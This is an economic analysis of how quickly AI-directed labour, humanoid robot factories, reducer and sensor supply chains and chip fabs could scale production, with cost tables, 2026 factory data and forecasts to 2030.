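Multiplying the gains from better workers and better firms counts some of the improvement twice. A well-run firm is more productive partly because it hires good people, trains them and gives them the right jobs. Suppose the best firms produce three times as much as the average, and their workers would produce 1.5 times as much as average workers anywhere. Then only a factor of two comes from the organisation. If AI direction had already doubled every worker's output, better organisation would raise it to four times the original level, whereas Forethought's method would multiply by the full three and give six.

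Nobody seems to have measured how large the overlap is. It can't be zero, since workers' education is one of the factors Binder uses to explain the gaps between plants.

### Would the new workers have machines to use?

Forethought offers no data for its last factor, a doubling of the manual workforce, saying only that the switch from office jobs "could easily be another 2X". Pay for physical work might rise and attract people, though Forethought notes that a large influx could hold it down. Many newcomers would be slower than experienced workers, at least for the first months.

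They would also need tools. If the number of machines stays the same, a common rule of thumb in economics is:

output = A × (machines)^0.5 × (workers)^0.5

Here A stands for everything else, including how well the firm is run. The exponents of 0.5 assume that labour is half of costs, which is also Forethought's very rough estimate for making buildings and equipment. Doubling the number of workers then multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

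Individual workplaces could do better or worse than this. A factory that runs a single shift could put the new people on a night shift and come close to doubling its output. The Indian weaving plants already ran 24 hours a day, year-round, so a second set of weavers would have found no free looms. On a building site, extra workers could do the many jobs that need only hand tools, but two crews can't use one crane at the same time.

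The table compares Forethought's estimate with two lower ones. The middle column uses the bottom of Forethought's ranges for workers and firms. The last column assumes that AI raises workers by one standard deviation, that firms' total factor productivity rises as much as the Indian plants' did, and that twice as many workers share the same machines.

| Source of gain | Forethought's estimate | Low end of Forethought's ranges | Cautious estimate |
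|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.7 | 1.17 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 10 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Neither of the lower totals accounts for overlap, so both may be too high. But the cautious estimate is based on what a few human consultants achieved in their first year, and an AI system that watched every worker and machine might do considerably better. Doubling physical output within a few years would still be extraordinary.

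The gain would also vary between industries, and would be largest in construction, assembly and repair, where people set the pace. A cement kiln already runs day and night with few workers, so better instructions would add little to its output. If building sites worked ten times faster, they would need ten times as much cement, which would require building more kilns first. Forethought allows for a similar limit when it estimates how quickly automated industry could double. By its figures, better workers and better firms would together cut the doubling time sixfold, but it calls that aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly, and suggests a two- to fourfold cut instead.

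## What robots cost and how robot factories are built

People working under AI direction would have to build most of the first robot factories, so the cost of a robot and the time a factory takes to start up both matter. In late 2026 a new humanoid costs from about $3,000 to more than $200,000. Chinese companies can build a factory in under a year, but a new factory may take much longer to reach its announced output.

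### What buyers pay

When a company talks about the cost of its robot, it may mean the price it advertises, what it spends to make each one, or a price it hopes to reach in a few years.

The most complete figures are for Digit, a humanoid that carries plastic boxes in warehouses. Its American maker, Agility Robotics, published its finances in September 2026 because it was about to list on the stock market. The latest version costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). A customer can also rent one for $8,500 a month. These are the company's planning figures, but an investor in the company has paid a similar price, buying five robots for about $210,000 each (Sankar, 2026, *Agility Robotics*).

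UBTECH, a Chinese company that makes humanoids for factories, seems to charge about half as much. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH sold 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026, with revenue of 590 million yuan from them. That is about 640,000 yuan ($96,000) per robot, though some of the revenue may have been for software or services.

Smaller humanoids and those for homes are far cheaper. PrimeBOT, another Chinese company, sells two "personal robots" from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), according to *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026). The American company 1X charges about 435,000 Czech crowns (roughly $20,000) for its household robot NEO, SMARTmania reports in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Elon Musk has suggested a similar price for Tesla's Optimus, but Tesla hasn't confirmed it, according to iProfesional's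 *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides*.

Robots without a human shape can be even cheaper. Denain and Rivière found four-legged robots for about $1,600, after Chinese manufacturers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. The enthusiast site Robots In Life gives a price of about $25,000 for an industrial arm made by FANUC, but this is only a rough guide because arms vary greatly in size. It puts the cost of retooling a factory at $500,000, so the arm may be a small part of the total cost.

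| Robot | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level four-legged robot | $1,600 | list price |
| PrimeBOT personal humanoid | $3,000 | list price |
| Unitree G1, a small humanoid | $16,000 | list price, from Robots In Life |
| 1X NEO | about $20,000 | list price |
| Tesla Optimus | about $20,000 | unconfirmed target |
| FANUC industrial arm | about $25,000 | rough figure |
| UBTECH full-size humanoid | about $96,000 | average revenue per robot |
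| Agility Digit | $200,000 to $210,000 | list price and one actual sale |

### What it costs to make one

Denain and Rivière compiled a bill of materials, a list of parts and their costs, for a fairly basic humanoid without dexterous hands. Their figures imply that the robot has about 22 reducers, precision gearboxes that lower a motor's speed to increase its turning force. It also needs motors, bearings, cameras, a battery, wiring, and sensors that measure the force and angle at its joints.

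Good hands add many more parts. Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, has designed a humanoid called IRON that can move in 76 independent ways. techAU's *XPENG’s IRON humanoid walks off a new production line* reports that 21 of these are in each hand, so the two hands account for more than half of the total.

For Digit, Agility puts the parts at about $150,000. It hopes to get this down to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 when it builds 10,000. Sankar adds $15,000 for delivery and installation and $15,000 a year for servicing. If those two costs stayed the same, the five-year cost would be:

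| Cost of one Digit over five years | At launch | At 1,000 a year (target) | At 10,000 a year (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | $150,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Delivery and installation | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Servicing | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | $240,000 | $165,000 | $120,000 |

So even if the parts cost a fifth as much, the total would only halve. Servicing would then be the largest cost, and Agility would gain more from a robot that rarely broke down than from cheaper motors. The table also leaves out factory labour and overheads. These are probably large at present, since Agility's cost of sales in 2025 was two and a half times its revenue.

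Parts get cheaper with volume mainly because a company can spread fixed costs over more robots. Suppose a mould for a leg casing costs $200,000. It adds $2,000 per robot if the company makes 100, but only $20 if it makes 10,000. A company making 100 robots might do better to cut each casing from a block of metal, even though that takes hours. Automated assembly lines are also easier to justify at high volume, and Denain and Rivière point out that humanoid makers have invested little in them because demand hasn't required it. Suppliers also charge less per motor when they can use a machine to make the same motor all week.

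Agility's last target implies a steep fall in the cost per robot, about 24% for every doubling of output. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 robots a year means doubling output about 3.3 times, while the cost per robot has to fall from 75,000 to 30,000, or 0.4 of what it was. Each doubling would therefore have to multiply the cost by 0.4^(1/3.3), or about 0.76.

UBTECH's prices make the first target look reasonable. The company sold full-size robots at a rate of about 1,800 a year for $96,000 each, so unless it sold them at a loss, the parts for each one must have cost less than that. But Agility may not be able to match Chinese costs. I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, reports that about 75% of Digit's parts come from the United States. NDTV quotes UBTECH's vice president Pang Jianxin as saying that mass-producing complex components without China's suppliers would be extremely difficult unless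 a company gave up its cost advantage completely.

Agility also has a financing problem. It has to build robots in large numbers before they become cheap, and it wants to rent most of them out. At launch costs, it would have to spend $150 million on parts for the first 1,000 robots before the rent came in, and it had $103 million in cash at the end of 2025. Investors would presumably provide the money gladly if robots could do most manual work, but today they have to guess whether customers will renew their rentals.

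### From an empty site to full output

A company that wants a factory to make 10,000 humanoids a year first needs a site with permits and a power connection, and then a building. Construction is fairly ordinary, because assembling robots doesn't require the extremely clean rooms that making chips does. While builders put up the shell, engineers order the presses, robot arms and test rigs that will go inside, and managers start hiring.

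Next the engineers install the production line and qualify each machine, which means proving that it does its job correctly every time. For example, they might run a press that pushes bearings into knee joints on several hundred joints and measure every one. If the bearings sit crooked in a few joints, they adjust the press and repeat the test. They also work out the best order for the steps and how to catch a loose cable before the cover goes on.

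The company then produces its first robots slowly and speeds up as it fixes problems. Workers can train while the factory is being built, so Denain and Rivière don't expect staffing to add much delay.

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if funding is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Their main example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The plant is a good comparison because car assembly resembles humanoid assembly more than most other manufacturing does, but it is also one of the fastest cases.

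Western companies can save time by converting car plants. Denain and Rivière put a full conversion at 6 to 10 months, and cite Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which took 8 to 10 months to switch from petrol to electric cars.

Tesla has since converted part of its plant in Fremont, California, from cars to humanoids. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May 2026. On 21 October, Tesla announced that it had started making robots there. The conversion therefore took about five and a half months, slightly quicker than Denain and Rivière's range. Tesla removed the old lines in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) from the Russian technology site iXBT.

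But these times cover only the period up to the first products. According to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026), Tesla has installed the "vast majority" of a line for a million robots a year, and Musk expects to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. Tesla still has about 10,000 parts and manufacturing processes to debug, and it hasn't finished designing the hands. Even on Musk's schedule, reaching the full rate will take more than twice as long as the conversion. The schedule may also slip, since Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* reports that Optimus has been delayed four times since 2022.

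A forecast based on reaching full production in 6 to 10 months would therefore be too optimistic for a new kind of robot. It might be about right for a second factory that copied a working one, because engineers would already have solved most of the problems.

### The factories of late 2026

UBTECH opened its factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. The company says a robot comes off the line every ten minutes and it went from 1,000 to 10,000 units in less than nine months. The 10,000 figure seems to refer to yearly capacity, since sales were much lower.

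At one robot every ten minutes, making 10,000 robots takes about 1,670 hours. A single eight-hour shift, five days a week, provides 2,080 hours a year, so one shift would be enough even if the line were stopped a fifth of the time. If the plant ran around the clock, seven days a week, with the same share of downtime, it could make about 42,000 robots a year, provided it had the parts and staff. Each robot also goes through more than four hours of testing, so at full pace at least 24 would be in testing at any moment.

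The humanoids at UBTECH's Liuzhou plant mostly handle materials, although the company advertises the plant as a place where robots build robots. They work alongside people, stacking and unstacking boxes on pallets and loading and carrying parts. The assembly line uses robotic arms and rotating workbenches, and driverless vehicles bring the parts. Factories have long used such arms and vehicles, so Liuzhou is a modern automated plant that has added some humanoids to its loading area. It isn't yet an example of robots reproducing themselves. Xpeng says it has automated more than 80% of the core steps on its humanoid production line in Guangzhou, but that level of automation doesn't require humanoids either.

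RoboFab, Agility Robotics' factory in Oregon, is the best example of the difference between capacity and output. The company announced it in 2023, a year after construction began, and predicted that it would make hundreds of robots in the first year and eventually more than 10,000 a year. By late 2026 Agility had built about ten of the latest version of its Digit robot, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). It sold no robots in the first half of that year, when its revenue was $174,362.

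Denain and Rivière estimate that Agility's RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year, but that looks too high. Sankar calculates that Agility moved about $10 million of robots from inventory into its rental fleet in 2025. At $150,000 or more each, that is at most 67 robots. Agility sold another $1.55 million of robots outright, or about seven at $210,000 each. Unless it kept many robots for its own use, it built fewer than 100 that year.

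RoboFab's output is limited by Agility's product schedule and by demand, rather than by the building. Agility is between models and won't make the new Digit generally available until the end of 2027. Customers have also been cautious. The logistics company GXO has three Digits at its warehouse in Georgia, the robot's best-known deployment, and its chief executive says the company hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids. One customer has ordered 1,000 robots from Agility, but that order would use only a tenth of the factory's annual capacity.

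| Factory | Space | Rated capacity per year | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | 14,000 square metres (about 150,000 square feet) | 10,000 | company sold 921 full-size robots in the half-year before the plant opened |
| Agility RoboFab, Oregon | 70,000 square feet | 10,000 | about ten of the latest model, probably fewer than 100 robots in 2025 |
| Tesla, Fremont | former Model S and Model X lines | 1 million | production began in October 2026, no count published |

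Two other Chinese companies deliver far more robots. Zhang cites estimates by the market research firm Smart Analytics Global that AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 44% of the world total, and that Unitree shipped about 5,900. Unitree's founder says the company has made 10,000 to 20,000 of its G1 model since May 2024. AgiBot reached its 15,000th robot in June 2026.

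These totals depend on what counts as a humanoid. UBTECH claims it sold 16,123 humanoids in the same half-year, which would make it the largest maker by far. But only 921 were full-size, so most of the rest were presumably small machines that the market researchers left out.

Production of small robots can rise quickly once a design is settled. PrimeBOT finished its 5,000th robot on 25 October and its 10,000th on 8 November. At that pace it would make about 130,000 a year. But a $3,000 companion robot is much easier to build than one that can work a shift in a warehouse, and those two weeks may not be typical.

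American makers of other humanoids are at an earlier stage. 1X is producing NEO at its factory in Hayward, California, but customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027. Figure has begun mass-producing its third model and showed the production line in a live stream in May. Tesla will keep its first robots inside the company to collect training data at what it calls the Optimus Academy.

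### What ten million humanoids a year would take

Denain and Rivière work out how much factory space the world would need to make 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 output. They start from RoboFab's target of 10,000 robots in 70,000 square feet and assume that the plant will manage only 60% of it. That gives:

6,000 robots / 70,000 square feet = about 0.09 robots per square foot per year

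10,000,000 robots / 0.09 = about 110 million square feet

RoboFab has never come close to even the reduced figure, so the estimate needs other evidence. Car plants provide some support, since they make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year. At Liuzhou's rated capacity of 0.07 robots per square foot, the plants would need about 150 million square feet running roughly one shift, or 36 million running day and night. The number of shifts therefore affects the required floor area more than any uncertainty about floor plans does.

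According to Denain and Rivière, 110 million square feet is roughly the area of 20 plants like Tesla's in Texas, or 5.5 million square feet each, not quite twice the size of Ford's Louisville plant. Tesla is building a second Optimus line in Texas for 10 million robots a year, so it expects one site to make as many robots as those 20 plants would. Even the million robots planned for Fremont would need 11 million square feet at Denain and Rivière's density, and Tesla has given them only the space where it used to make two car models.

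Tesla would have to build humanoids much faster than anyone does now. Its target of 20,000 robots a week means one every 30 seconds, day and night, compared with one every ten minutes at Liuzhou. This may be possible eventually, since carmakers build at high speed and a humanoid is smaller than a car. For now, Tesla's capacities are better treated as ambitions, and the 20 plants as the more cautious estimate.

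The number of workers needed is even less certain. Denain and Rivière expect 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. But Agility planned more than 500 workers for 10,000 robots a year, which would mean at least 500,000 workers for 10 million robots a year. If each works 2,000 hours a year, each robot takes at least 100 hours of labour, compared with 8 to 24 hours in Denain and Rivière's range. Larger plants with more automation should need fewer people per robot, but even reaching 24 hours would take a more than fourfold improvement. Half a million workers would still not be many for an industry of this importance, especially if AI were freeing people from office jobs.

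The plants would also be fairly cheap. Agility spent $6.4 million on property and equipment in 2024 and 2025 and plans to spend about $8 million more by 2028. If that $14.4 million were enough to make 10,000 robots a year, making 10 million robots a year would take a thousand times as much, or about $14 billion. This is probably too low, because it leaves out whatever Agility spent before 2024, and the company may well need more equipment before it can make 10,000 robots a year.

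Tesla's spending gives a much higher figure. The company expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, up from about $8.5 billion in 2025, for Optimus, robotaxis and other hardware. If the whole $16.5 billion increase went into a line for a million robots a year, capacity for 10 million a year would cost $165 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because Optimus accounts for only part of the increase and some of that money is going into the Texas plant.

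Assembly plants for 10 million humanoids a year would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, though with so little data the true figure could easily be outside that range. The parts would cost far more than the plants. At Agility's most optimistic target of $30,000 per robot, parts for 10 million humanoids would cost $300 billion a year, and the suppliers would also need factories.

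## Robot parts, and how many robots could be made by 2030

A robot maker can build only as many robots as it can get parts for. Denain and Rivière estimate that existing suppliers could make enough parts for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly ten times what the industry was on course to ship in 2026. They think output could reach several million a year by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

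### How fast production is growing

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025, and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
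| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a weak guide to the future. Doubling every six months means growing about 4,000-fold in six years, and on that trend Denain and Rivière get roughly 75 million humanoids a year in 2031. Doubling every eight months would mean only 512-fold growth and about 8 million humanoids a year. A few years of tiny numbers aren't enough to estimate the doubling time that precisely, since a single large order could change it. Research demand is also limited, since a laboratory that has bought two humanoids doesn't need a thousand. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers use those for inspection and security.

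Growth in 2026 has been slightly slower than the trend. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same starting point as Denain and Rivière. The firm then counted 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and projected more than 50,000 for the year, which it called growth of 210% (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Output that triples in a year doubles about every seven and a half months. According to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), makers shipped just over 16,000 in the third quarter, up from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half. That implies a doubling time of about eight months, which is fairly close to the projected rate.

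Other counts of humanoid shipments differ widely. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). For 2025, TechNode (2026) reports that the market research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, while the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, found about 7,000. The federation's figure covers robots taller than 140 centimetres sold for commercial and professional use, according to its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

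Few of these robots work in industry. Counterpoint Research estimates that 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, together about 4,000 robots. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and producing training data. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks. Carmakers were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants", the IFR's secretary general said in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026).

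Ordinary industrial robots are still far more common. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and forecasts 806,000 for 2029. IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) put 2024 installations at 542,000, 2% below the 2022 record, so the 2025 total was less than 10% above that record. On IFR's figures, installations have grown even more slowly since 2022 than Denain and Rivière's eight-year doubling time suggests.

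### Why reducers set the ceiling

A reducer lets a fast but weak motor lift a heavy leg, because it gives up speed for turning force:

force at the joint = force of the motor × gear ratio × efficiency

If a motor turns 3,000 times a minute, a reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 makes the joint turn 30 times a minute. If the gears lose a fifth of the power to friction, the joint has 80 times the motor's turning force. The gears have to fit together very closely, because looseness at the shoulder causes a much larger error at the hand.

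Humanoids use three main types of reducer. In a planetary reducer, a central gear drives several small gears that roll around the inside of a toothed ring. It suits joints that carry a lot of weight, such as those in the thigh. A cycloidal reducer, common in elbows, has a disc that wobbles inside a ring of pins. A strain wave reducer (also called a harmonic drive), used in wrists and fingers, bends a thin, flexible gear into an oval so that it touches the stiff ring around it only at two opposite points. If the flexible gear has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor moves the flexible gear by two teeth, which gives a ratio of 100 to 1 in a very small space.

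To find the ceiling for each type, Denain and Rivière divide the world's annual supply by the number that one humanoid needs:

| Reducer | Supply per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The real limit today is lower, because other machines need reducers too. An industrial arm typically has six joints, so 600,000 arms a year would use about 3.6 million of the 17 million reducers in the table. Designers can often replace one type of reducer with another, but this can't raise the limit very much. Even if all 17 million were interchangeable and went to humanoids with 22 each, they would be enough for about 770,000 robots.

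The estimate for strain wave reducers may be too high. Laifual Drive (2026) describes itself as the world's third-largest maker of them, but its *Laifual (03952.HK) Announces 2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports shipments of 239,500 in the first half of the year. At that rate, the company would supply about 4% of the estimated 12 million a year, which seems low for the third-largest maker. Even 6 million a year would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, and the overall ceiling would stay the same.

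Supply is also growing quickly. Laifual increased its capacity from 39,600 reducers a month at the end of 2025 to 64,800 in July 2026, and aims for 80,000 by the end of the year. It was using 95% of its capacity and had orders for more than 400,000 reducers, or about six months of production. EYOU Robot, a Shanghai company, sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). That forecast was made at a trade show, so it deserves less weight than Laifual's accounts. Planetary reducers have also become a key source of growth for the manufacturer Apex Dynamics, according to Liao's *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (2026).

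Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a sudden rise in demand. Making reducers requires micrometre precision, whereas making chips requires nanometre precision and very clean rooms. Suppliers could also use faster methods. 张 (2026), in *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫*, reports that most companies still machine the parts of one kind of reducer, but that the car-parts supplier Schaeffler has switched to stamping them. Assembling a single joint still takes dozens of bolts, which hardly matters when making a hundred robots but is a serious nuisance when making a million.

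### Screws, sensors, magnets and hands

Once companies had enough reducers, they would run short of other parts. The figures below again assume that the world's entire supply of each part goes to humanoids.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|
| High-resolution encoder | measures the angle of a joint | 1.25 million |
| Torque sensor | measures the turning force at a joint | 1.25 million |
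| Planetary roller screw | turns a motor's rotation into a strong straight push | 1.5 million |
| Ball screw or lead screw | does the same for lighter loads | 2.5 million each |
| Motion controller | coordinates the motors | 3.75 million |
| Servo motor | moves a joint to a chosen position | about 4.5 million |

Denain and Rivière think these figures are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output. The supply of ordinary electronics is not an obstacle. For example, the world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them.

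Magnets could be a problem because China restricts exports of the rare-earth materials used to make them. Robot motors generally use strong permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, including small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, which help the magnets keep their strength when hot. According to Patsnap, a company that sells patent data, Elon Musk said in early 2025 that the export controls were directly limiting production of Tesla's Optimus. Manufacturers can use less of these two metals by concentrating them near the surfaces of the magnet's crystals, but Patsnap found just 64 patent filings on this among about 530,000 on actuators and motion control.

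Export controls would affect who makes the robots more than how many the world makes. Chinese companies account for 97% of humanoid shipments by WAM's figures, and they can buy magnets in China. American and European companies would have to wait for parts. The controls would reduce the world total only if Chinese factories couldn't expand enough to make up for the lost American and European production.

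Dexterous hands could considerably lower the ceilings on robot production. Denain and Rivière's figure of 22 reducers is for a fairly basic robot, but they report that the current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If every hand actuator needed its own strain wave reducer, a robot would use 112 of them, and the present supply would be enough for only about 107,000 robots. Existing factories might not be able to make finger reducers, which are much smaller than the others. Denain and Rivière suggest more cautiously that demand per robot could triple or more.

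But some hands need fewer gears. The Chinese company BrainCo drives the finger joints of its latest hand directly with small motors. Good hands that cost tens of thousands of yuan a few years ago now sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,490). Many warehouse jobs don't need fingers at all, and Physical Intelligence's robots made espresso with two-fingered grippers. The companies that need robots soonest would probably buy the simpler ones.

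### What happened in earlier ramp-ups

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how much a sudden rise in demand can speed up production. They compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column shows the factor after the shock divided by the factor before it.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
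| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber and drones. For humanoids, they suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the industry is making about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, so the shock would raise it to between 3.5 and 5.5 times. After three years:

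200,000 × 3.5³ = about 9 million a year

200,000 × 5.5³ = about 33 million a year

Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million. The starting point looks reasonable. Makers shipped humanoids at a rate of 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026. If that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027.

American tanks seem the best comparison, because their output was already growing 2.57 times a year before the shock, almost exactly the pace assumed for humanoids. If humanoid production then grew as fast as tank production did, it would reach about 18 million a year. Car plants could provide some of the capacity, as they did for military vehicles during the war, and Tesla has already converted part of one. So far, specialised robot companies such as AgiBot and Unitree make most humanoids.

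The comparison is weaker for parts. Humanoids depend on precision gearboxes from a fairly small industry, so synthetic rubber is a closer comparison. Synthetic rubber output grew fastest of all, but from almost nothing, and building the industry took four years even with huge government funding.

Demand would also be different. A wartime government can order a company to stop making cars, but no customer for robots could. But military orders disappear when the war ends, so suppliers have reason to worry about being left with empty factories. Robots that could replace a large share of manual labour would probably find buyers for decades, and the profits could attract far more money than any of these wars did for a single product. Denain and Rivière don't claim to know whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the evidence isn't enough to tell.

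### How many robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière's final estimates are lower than the wartime comparison suggests, because they allow for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of parts. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. The table shows the yearly production rate Denain and Rivière think makers could reach by the end of 2030.

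| | Humanoids | Four-legged robots | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly achievable | 1.5–3 million | 2–5 million | 100–200 million |
| Plausible | 5–10 million | 8–15 million | 300–500 million |
| High end | over 15 million (only if things go unusually well) | 20 million (plausible, but near the limit of reducer supply) | 1 billion (hard to reach) |

The humanoid estimates closely follow the supply of reducers. Four times today's output would be enough for 2 million robots, in the middle of the "clearly achievable" range. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could rise 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million robots. Making more than 15 million would require an even larger increase, and probably robots with simple hands.

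Laifual's expansion suggests that a 30-fold increase is at least possible. It plans to double its capacity in 2026, and an industry that doubled every year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030 would grow 32-fold. But Laifual has just raised money on the stock market and started from a small base. For the whole industry to double every year, the companies that make gear-cutting machines would have to expand too, or suppliers would have to adopt methods like stamping.

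Robot arms would compete for the same reducers. Denain and Rivière think a shock could shorten the doubling time for arm production to 10 to 16 months. Production would then grow from about 700,000 arms a year at the end of 2027 to roughly 3 to 8 million a year by the end of 2030. With six joints each, those arms would need 20 to 50 million reducers a year, more than the world makes now. Some of the reducers in the humanoid forecast would probably go into arms instead, which could be a better use for them in factories.

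Without a shock, analysts expect much lower numbers. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoids a year by 2030 (WAM), and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million (Reuters). Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s (Fortune, 2026). Bank of America's forecast started from 90,000 shipments in 2026, which now looks too high. Makers had shipped about 38,000 by the end of September, so they would have to ship 52,000 in the last three months, over three times as many as in the third quarter. Even 1.5 million a year therefore seems to require robots much more useful than today's.

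### Could car plants make a billion robots a year?

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a far higher figure. He estimates that converted car plants could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps within five years. His calculation treats factory capacity as a matter of weight:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg / 80 kg per robot = about 1.7 billion robots

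Todd then halves the result, because a plant designed for cars would be less efficient at making robots. That gives about 840 million, which he rounds to a billion.

Much of the difference comes from Todd's use of weight, which implies that a plant could make about nine robots in place of each car. Denain and Rivière's comparison of floor space implies slightly less than one robot per car, so converting every car plant in the world would give only about 80 million robots a year. Floor space seems the better guide, because a humanoid's many small joints take time to assemble and test however little they weigh, while a plant can press a car's heavy steel panels in seconds.

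The rest of the difference comes from how many plants are converted. Ten million humanoids a year would need about an eighth of the floor space of the world's car industry, while Todd's estimate uses all of it. He allows five years, two more than Denain and Rivière, which would give companies time to convert more plants. If output grew from 10 million another 3.5-fold in each of those two years, it would reach about 120 million. That is fairly close to the figure based on floor space, and about 100 million a year seems a more defensible estimate for five years than a billion. Even that would be very ambitious and would leave hardly any plants to make cars.

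Parts are an even larger obstacle to reaching Todd's estimate. At 22 reducers per robot, 840 million robots a year would need over 18 billion reducers, about 1,100 times the present annual supply. Part of the car industry could help, since automatic gearboxes contain planetary gears and suppliers such as Schaeffler already make parts for robots. Todd warns that a particular component, such as a sensor, might hold up production. To get from 200,000 robots a year to 840 million in five years, makers would have to multiply output by 5.3 every year, which is faster than in any of the wartime cases. Todd thinks it would take much longer without converted car plants. Doubling output every year from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years.

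Both forecasts leave out the speedup from AI and robots. Todd guesses that help from a superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than in the past. Denain and Rivière expect robots that build robots to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production.

Robots probably wouldn't help much on the assembly line at first, because assembly would need fairly few workers. They could be more useful for building new factories and making the machines that cut gears, because those tasks limit production in the first two years. The effect would soon become much larger. Ten million humanoids working around the clock at human speed would work as many hours as about 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, and the factories would add another ten million humanoids every year.

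## How chip fabs are built, what they cost and how long they take

Robots also need chips, and a chip factory, or fab, takes much longer to start up than a robot factory. A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production, according to C.C. Wei, chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). An advanced fab also costs more than $10 billion, whereas Agility equipped its robot factory for millions of dollars.

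### What happens inside a fab

A fab makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. It builds dozens or hundreds of copies of a chip on each wafer, layer by layer. To add a layer of wiring, a deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film of insulator, and another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating on top. A lithography machine then projects a pattern of light onto the coating. Chemicals wash away the parts that the light has changed, and an etching machine cuts grooves into the film where it is now bare. Other machines fill the grooves with metal and polish the surface flat. After measuring the result, the fab starts on the next layer.

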